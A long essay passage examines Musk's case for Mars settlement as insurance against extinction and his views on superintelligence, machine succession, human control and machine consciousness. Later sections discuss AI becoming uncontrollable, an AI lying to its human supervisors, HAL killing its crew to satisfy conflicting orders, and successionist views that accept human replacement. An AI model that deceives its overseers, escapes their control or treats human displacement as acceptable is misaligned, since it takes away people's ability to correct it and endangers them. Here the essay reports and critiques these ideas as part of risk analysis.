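It is also unclear who would pay for a city on Mars, since the planet has no obvious export. Patel suggested part of an answer when he said that SpaceX keeps finding new sources of revenue on the way. Its satellite internet business made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, which could pay for many rockets but probably not for a city that needs decades of imports.

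None of this makes settlement impossible, and the Weinersmiths don't claim that it does. They would rather spend decades on research and then send many people than start with a small, fragile outpost. The delay would matter little for natural hazards. It is harder to justify if the worry is human-made disasters, but those are also the most likely to spread to Mars.

Adam Becker, a science writer who trained as an astrophysicist, argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that even just after the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs hit, Earth was a better place to live than Mars is now. Earth still had breathable air and liquid water, and some mammals survived.

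A Mars settlement doesn't have to be pleasant to serve as a backup, however. People caught in an impact would have no sealed greenhouses or spare power, while settlers on Mars would already have both. But anyone who can build a sealed greenhouse on Mars could build one on Earth, in Norway for example, for much less.

### Shelters on Earth

The philosopher Nick Beckstead studied purpose-built shelters in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015) and doubted that they would add much. Governments already have bunkers, submarines spend months underwater, and some peoples live with almost no outside contact. Most of the disasters he considered would either leave enough survivors anyway or kill the people in the shelters too.

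His argument also weakens the case for Mars as a safeguard. A settlement there would prevent human extinction only if a disaster killed everyone on Earth, including people in bunkers and submarines, but did not reach Mars. Very few natural events would do that.

An engineered pandemic is probably the best candidate. The journey to Mars takes about six months or more, so most infections would become apparent before a ship landed. Mars also has a practical advantage over a bunker. A bunker crew has to wait for a disaster that may never come, and someone will eventually cut its funding, whereas Martians would live on Mars because it was their home. A million of them might also be able to keep an industrial economy going, which a few hundred people underground could not.

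That may not justify the price. The one per cent of world output that Musk may have had in mind for Mars would pay for a hundred $10 billion shelters in the first year alone. Some could be on inhabited remote islands, with long quarantines for visitors and enough supplies to restart farming and industry. The shelters wouldn't protect people from a superintelligence, though Mars probably wouldn't offer much protection either.

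Joseph Gottlieb, a philosopher who defends settlement as insurance, claims less for it than Musk does. Ian Stoner had argued that humans should not colonise Mars because they would damage a place of great scientific interest. In *Space Colonization and Existential Risk* (2019), Gottlieb replies that reducing the risk of extinction could be important enough to make the damage permissible, but he doesn't claim that this creates a duty to go. His reply works only if a settlement would reduce the risk, so it is stronger for asteroids and pandemics than for AI.

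### Dangers that settlement would create

The formula above leaves out any new risk that comes from going to Mars. In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that expanding into space would make human extinction more likely. Asteroid defence is one of his clearest examples. A spacecraft that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it, and far more asteroids would miss Earth if left alone than would hit it.

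He also expects independent settlements to become military rivals and to take up technologies that governments on Earth have restricted. Superintelligence could be one of them. A worldwide limit on building it would be much less effective if a laboratory on Mars could ignore it.

In the table, a perfect backup against natural hazards lowers the chance of extinction by 0.005 percentage points, or 1 in 20,000. If settling Mars raised that chance by more than this in other ways, it would do more harm than good as a defence against nature. Nobody can measure risks this small, so neither Deudney nor the supporters of settlement can show whether it would.

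The best reply to Deudney is that much of the danger will exist even if nobody settles Mars, because companies and armies want big reusable rockets to launch satellites. Diverting an asteroid toward Earth would also take years, during which other countries could notice and respond. But this reply does little to address the danger of hostile settlements, which would exist only if somebody founded them.

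Émile P. Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, took that worry further in *Space Colonization and Suffering Risks* (2018). Torres imagines humans spreading through the galaxy and evolving into different species. With no common government, and too much distance between them for trust or deterrence, each species would have reason to strike first. Mars is a much milder case, because radio signals reach it in minutes and settlers would be foolish to attack Earth while they needed its supplies. But Mars could serve as a backup only once it no longer needed those supplies, and by then the settlers would have lost their main reason to keep the peace.

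The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied to Torres in 2019, arguing that colonising space remains humanity's only long-term option. His argument supports leaving eventually, but Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, which leaves plenty of time to work out the biology, law and arms control before anyone moves.

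## Would machine minds without humans count as success?

Musk told Patel that the important thing was consciousness, and he only hoped that some of it would be human. Whether a future with only machines could satisfy him depends on how much humans matter to him for their own sake, and on whether the machines would feel anything.

### Accepting machine succession

Some AI researchers welcome machine succession, in which artificial minds replace humans as the main bearers of intelligence. In 1987 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that machines would grow into "something transcending everything we know", and that we could take pride in them as our descendants. Moravec also expected people to discard their bodies and move their minds into code, so humans, or at least copies of them, would be among the successors (Wright, 2026, *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity*).

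Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* relays remarks that Richard Sutton, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, made to the *Wall Street Journal*. Sutton compared making AI to having a child and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn the child off. He sees nothing sacred about humans, who are "the most interesting part of the universe right now" but may not stay so. He thought their replacement "would be OK" if they were really holding the universe back from being as good as it could be.

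The comparison with children explains much of the appeal, since most parents hope their children will outlive and outdo them, but parents don't expect their children to kill them. Someone could agree with Sutton that a universe of thriving machines would be good and still think it monstrous to kill eight billion people to get there. His test covers only how good the universe ends up and omits what anyone owes the people already in it.

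Others treat human survival as essential. Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, rejects the idea that our only chance is for AI to find us worth keeping. He wants an international ban on developing superintelligence.

Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2025) sets out the writer Émile P. Torres's distinction between people who think successors should replace our species and those who think it hardly matters whether humans survive once successors exist. Musk fits neither description exactly, because he says he is "very pro-human". Mowshowitz won't quite call him a successionist either, but thinks he is "not all that torn up" about the possible loss of humans.

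### The quarrel with Larry Page

In his best-known story about AI, Musk sides firmly with humans. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account. At his 44th birthday celebration in Napa Valley in July 2015, Musk argued with Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, in front of other guests. Page said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Musk said that if that happened, the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "speciesist", someone who favours humans over digital forms of life.

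Musk is the main source for this story, but not the only one. Metz and colleagues spoke to two people who were at the party. In his book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark recalls Page arguing there that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. So the argument probably happened, and Page probably defended some kind of machine succession.

The harshest remark attributed to Page has weaker support. Musk testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived (Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* prints the testimony). Musk first gave his version under oath in April 2026, according to TechCrunch's *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship*. The alleged remark is much starker than a prediction that people and machines will merge, which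 Musk himself was making by 2018.

Musk also had a reason to tell the story this way. He was suing OpenAI for more than $150 billion, arguing that it had betrayed its charitable mission, and he told the jury, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist'". KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI, though the verdict doesn't settle what Page said. The date of the quarrel is also uncertain. Isaacson's biography puts it at Musk's birthday party in 2013, according to Fox Business' *I f----ing like humanity, dude*. If so, the insult came about two years before OpenAI was founded and is less likely to have been the immediate cause of its founding.

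Page doesn't seem to have given his own account in public. The nearest thing is a 2014 remark, quoted in Fortune (2023), in which he called Musk's wish to go to Mars and "back up humanity" a "worthy goal". He may just have been praising a friend, or may have changed his mind since, but the remark is some evidence that he cared whether humans survive.

Musk retold the story in December 2026. According to the translation 虎嗅网 published, he recalled telling Page that they had to make sure humans, and not only machine consciousness, still existed in the future. At the time of the fire pit argument, Musk would probably have objected to the "ideally" in his answer to Patel.

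### Less than one per cent

Musk gave Patel a practical reason for no longer insisting on human control. He expects humans to account for less than 1% of all intelligence at some point after AI exceeds the sum of human intelligence, and in Patel's transcript he says it is "difficult to imagine" that humans would then be in charge. He later says that if there were a million times more silicon intelligence than biological, it would be foolish to assume that anyone could control it.

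The human share could fall quickly. If AI matched all human minds combined in 2031 and then doubled every year, the human share would drop below 1% by 2038 and reach about one part in a million by 2051. The doubling rate is invented, but any steady growth would eventually make the human share just as small.

A group with a small share of the total intelligence can still be in control. The directors of a large company have far less than 1% of its brainpower, but they can run it because employees need their salaries, obey the law and think at roughly the same speed as the board. Machines a million times more capable might lack all of these restraints, and people could no longer check their work. Musk's conclusion is therefore plausible if the gap is that large, though the 1% figure doesn't establish it. Mowshowitz gives him credit for admitting the problem, but points out that he still plans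 to build AI he can't control.

At the OpenAI trial, Musk compared AI to a "very smart child". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported his view that nobody can control such a child once it grows up, but parents can first teach it to be honest and good. This is close to Sutton's comparison, but Musk expects the right upbringing to keep the parents alive.

### Would a curious AI keep us?

Musk most wants to teach AI to be curious. xAI's stated mission is to understand the universe, and Musk argued to Patel that human survival follows from it. He reasoned that an AI must exist and be curious to pursue this mission. It will want more intelligence, of more kinds, because that helps it understand more. It will also want to know what becomes of humanity, which is more interesting than what becomes of a pile of rocks. He said he loves Mars but finds it "kind of boring" compared with Earth.

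Patel replied that humans are also trying to understand the universe, but they haven't helped chimpanzees spread. Musk pointed out that people could exterminate chimpanzees and have chosen to give them protected zones instead. That is true, but chimpanzees are endangered, largely because people hunt them and clear their forests. These people don't hate chimpanzees, and many might find them interesting, but they want the land or the meat more.

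Patel then asked whether humans are really the most interesting thing an AI could make from the same atoms. Musk said only that "we're more interesting than rocks", but an AI that could rearrange a planet would have many other options. Musk also argued that extra copies of the same robot would add little, whereas eliminating humanity would lose all the information about how it might develop. Patel suggested that the AI could make a million different varieties of robot, and Musk had no real reply. Sutton starts from the same idea, that humans matter because they are interesting, and concludes that humans may one day be dispensable.

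Musk made a better argument when he asked how many more robots or solar cells an AI would gain by eliminating humanity, and said the number would be very small. Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could use the rest would give up almost nothing by leaving Earth to us. Even a slight interest in humans might then be enough for it to do so. But the argument is weaker early on, before an AI can use resources beyond Earth. It would find its power stations and factories here, and humans might still be able to switch it off or build a rival.

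Mowshowitz also objects that if the AI wants to find out where humanity will go, the easiest way is to make the answer "nowhere". He adds that an AI that kept humans because they were interesting might not keep them happy. Historians, for example, tend to find a war more interesting than a quiet decade. An AI might also get most of the information it wanted from recordings, stored DNA and a few thousand people.

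Patel also doubted that skill at finding the truth brings good values. Soviet and Nazi scientists discovered new physics, he said, and he wouldn't want them to become ever more powerful. Musk replied that such people were stuck in systems they couldn't escape, and that the Nazis had put the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun on death row. In fact the Gestapo arrested von Braun in March 1944 and held him for about two weeks, after which he went back to work on the V-2, a missile that killed thousands of people. His case supports Patel's point, because he was good at physics and still built weapons for the Nazis.

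Musk said that "reality is the best verifier" because nobody can fool physics. Patel pointed out that an AI could get its physics right and still lie to the humans supervising it. Musk answered only that humans already fool each other all the time. When Patel asked how xAI would deal with the problem, Musk said he wanted better tools for looking inside an AI's "mind" to find where its reasoning went wrong.

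The argument also starts from a company's mission, which may differ from the goals its AI acquires. Musk said he would remind Grok, "that's your daddy. Don't forget to expand human consciousness", but a reminder won't influence a system that doesn't already care. He conceded much of this, telling Patel that "these things are only probabilities" and that the AI might not adhere to its mission. The argument then supports only the claim that a curious AI might have some reason to keep humans, and that an AI with no curiosity might have less.

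### From children to chimpanzees

By the time Isaacson interviewed him in October 2026, Musk was using Patel's chimpanzee comparison in his own forecast, with humans as the animals in the reserve. In the edited translation on 虎嗅网, he doesn't expect a superintelligence to enslave people and suggests it may not care about ruling them.

He still relied on curiosity in that interview, saying that a curious AI would value human civilisation as a specimen of evolution and would find a multiplanetary one far richer than a dead universe. But he now described worse treatment of humans than he had in February, when he thought Grok would "care about expanding human civilization". In October he expected AI to observe humans from a distance, which would leave them, like animals in a reserve, with no say over their limits. A superintelligence that studied humans without helping them would fit his October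 account and would still leave them stuck on one planet.

Musk also told Isaacson that developers must never force an AI to believe contradictory statements, since this could drive it to extreme behaviour. His example, which he had also given Patel, was HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has orders to deliver the astronauts to their destination and to hide the purpose of the trip, so it decides to kill them and deliver their bodies. Mowshowitz draws a different lesson, that HAL followed its orders literally rather than doing what the people who gave them wanted. An AI told to preserve interesting information about humanity could go wrong in the same way without lying.

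### Machines that feel nothing

If humans died out, machines could keep the "light of consciousness" burning only if they were conscious, and intelligence doesn't guarantee that. Tegmark defines intelligence as the "ability to accomplish complex goals," according to sive.rs' notes on *Life 3.0*. Consciousness means having experiences, such as feeling pain or tasting coffee. A chess program can beat any human player, but it presumably feels nothing.

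Musk uses "consciousness" and "intelligence" somewhat interchangeably. He told Patel that "most consciousness, or most intelligence" would be AI, then added that consciousness was "more of a debatable thing". He also said he thinks understanding requires consciousness, which would mean that an AI that understood the universe had to be conscious, but he gave no argument for this. If "understanding" means making correct predictions and inventions, a machine might manage it without any inner life.

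In *Superintelligence*, which Musk recommended on the day of the boot loader tweet, Bostrom imagined a society full of economic and technological marvels in which nobody is conscious and so nobody benefits. He called it "a Disneyland without children". Such a civilisation could fill the galaxy with factories and telescopes and still lack what Musk calls the light of consciousness.

Tegmark would accept artificial minds as humanity's successors, but only if they were conscious. According to SuperSummary's study guide to his book, he thinks a universe without consciousness has no meaning. On this view, it would not be enough for intelligence to continue, as Musk hopes, if consciousness did not.

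Research in 2025 and 2026 has not settled whether AI systems feel anything, partly because scientists don't agree on what produces consciousness in people. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, which included supporters of rival theories, published a study in *Nature* that tested two leading theories of consciousness on 256 volunteers. The results contradicted important predictions of both. The same year, Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic planted concepts in the internal activity of AI models and reported in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that the best model noticed and named them about 20% of the time. This shows a limited ability to self-monitor, which a system might have without feeling anything. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), by Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, weighed the evidence under many theories and found that it counted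 against consciousness in language models from 2024, but not decisively.

This uncertainty gives even a committed successionist a reason to keep humans. If there is a one in three chance that machines never feel anything, then replacing every human with machines carries a one in three chance of replacing human experience with nothing. Keeping people alive alongside the machines would avoid most of that risk and sacrifice little. Musk argued in December that humans are a safety net in case digital minds are not robust. The same reasoning applies at least as well to the possibility that they are not conscious.

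### Taking part in the race

Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, is his oldest practical answer to the problem of keeping humans involved. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that Musk told the court in April that its goal was "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis". Merging people with machines would avoid having to choose between them. An implant might speed up communication between a brain and a computer, but if the brain does only a millionth of the thinking, as Musk's own figures imply, a faster connection won't put it in charge. It might let some people follow what the machines are doing, which would have some value.

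His other answer is to build the AI himself. In August 2026 he spoke to staff at Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools that SpaceX had bought for $60 billion. He reportedly told them that AI would inevitably become impossible for humans to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build it before anyone else. Landymore (2026) relays *The Information*'s report in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* and objects that if nobody can control the technology, it shouldn't matter who builds it first.

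Musk could answer with his comparison to a child. Parents who can't control an adult may still have shaped the child, so the first builder might matter a great deal. But this answer depends on whether Musk's company is good at teaching values, and the evidence isn't encouraging. Landymore notes that Grok has called itself an incarnation of Hitler. Mowshowitz writes that xAI's former safety team has left, and that Musk responded by dismissing such teams as a way to reassure outsiders and saying that safety was everyone's job. Musk also tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the OpenAI trial, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026).

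At the same trial, he argued that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people who want to make money from it. He later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). This inconsistency is harder to explain away than the Cursor remark.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the leading AI companies to slow down, and Wright lists Musk among those who quickly endorsed the call. A company can race while supporting a slowdown without contradicting itself, if it thinks that stopping alone would only let a rival take the lead. But if the companies could agree to slow down, uncontrollable AI is not inevitable, and Bensinger's ban deserves more attention than Musk has given it.

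In October, Musk proposed a much smaller safeguard to Isaacson. He wanted each leading company to give its main rivals full access to a new model a week before release. If the rivals found that it could help someone build a nuclear weapon, for example, the developer would have to delay it and fix the problem. Rivals have the skill and motive to find faults, but a week is short, and Musk doubted that OpenAI could take part because he doesn't trust Sam Altman, who runs it.

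Musk generally answers the charge of inconsistency by saying that it is better to take part in the AI race than to watch, since a participant may be able to steer it. He tried this before, when he helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. In July 2026 he told *The Economist* that this may have done the opposite of what he intended, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). He told Isaacson that OpenAI's turn to commerce had set off the fiercest part of the race, and that Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded to make AI safer, had intensified it. He has far more power over xAI than he ever had over OpenAI, but he would have to use it to make Grok safer, and so far he has mostly used it to speed up development.
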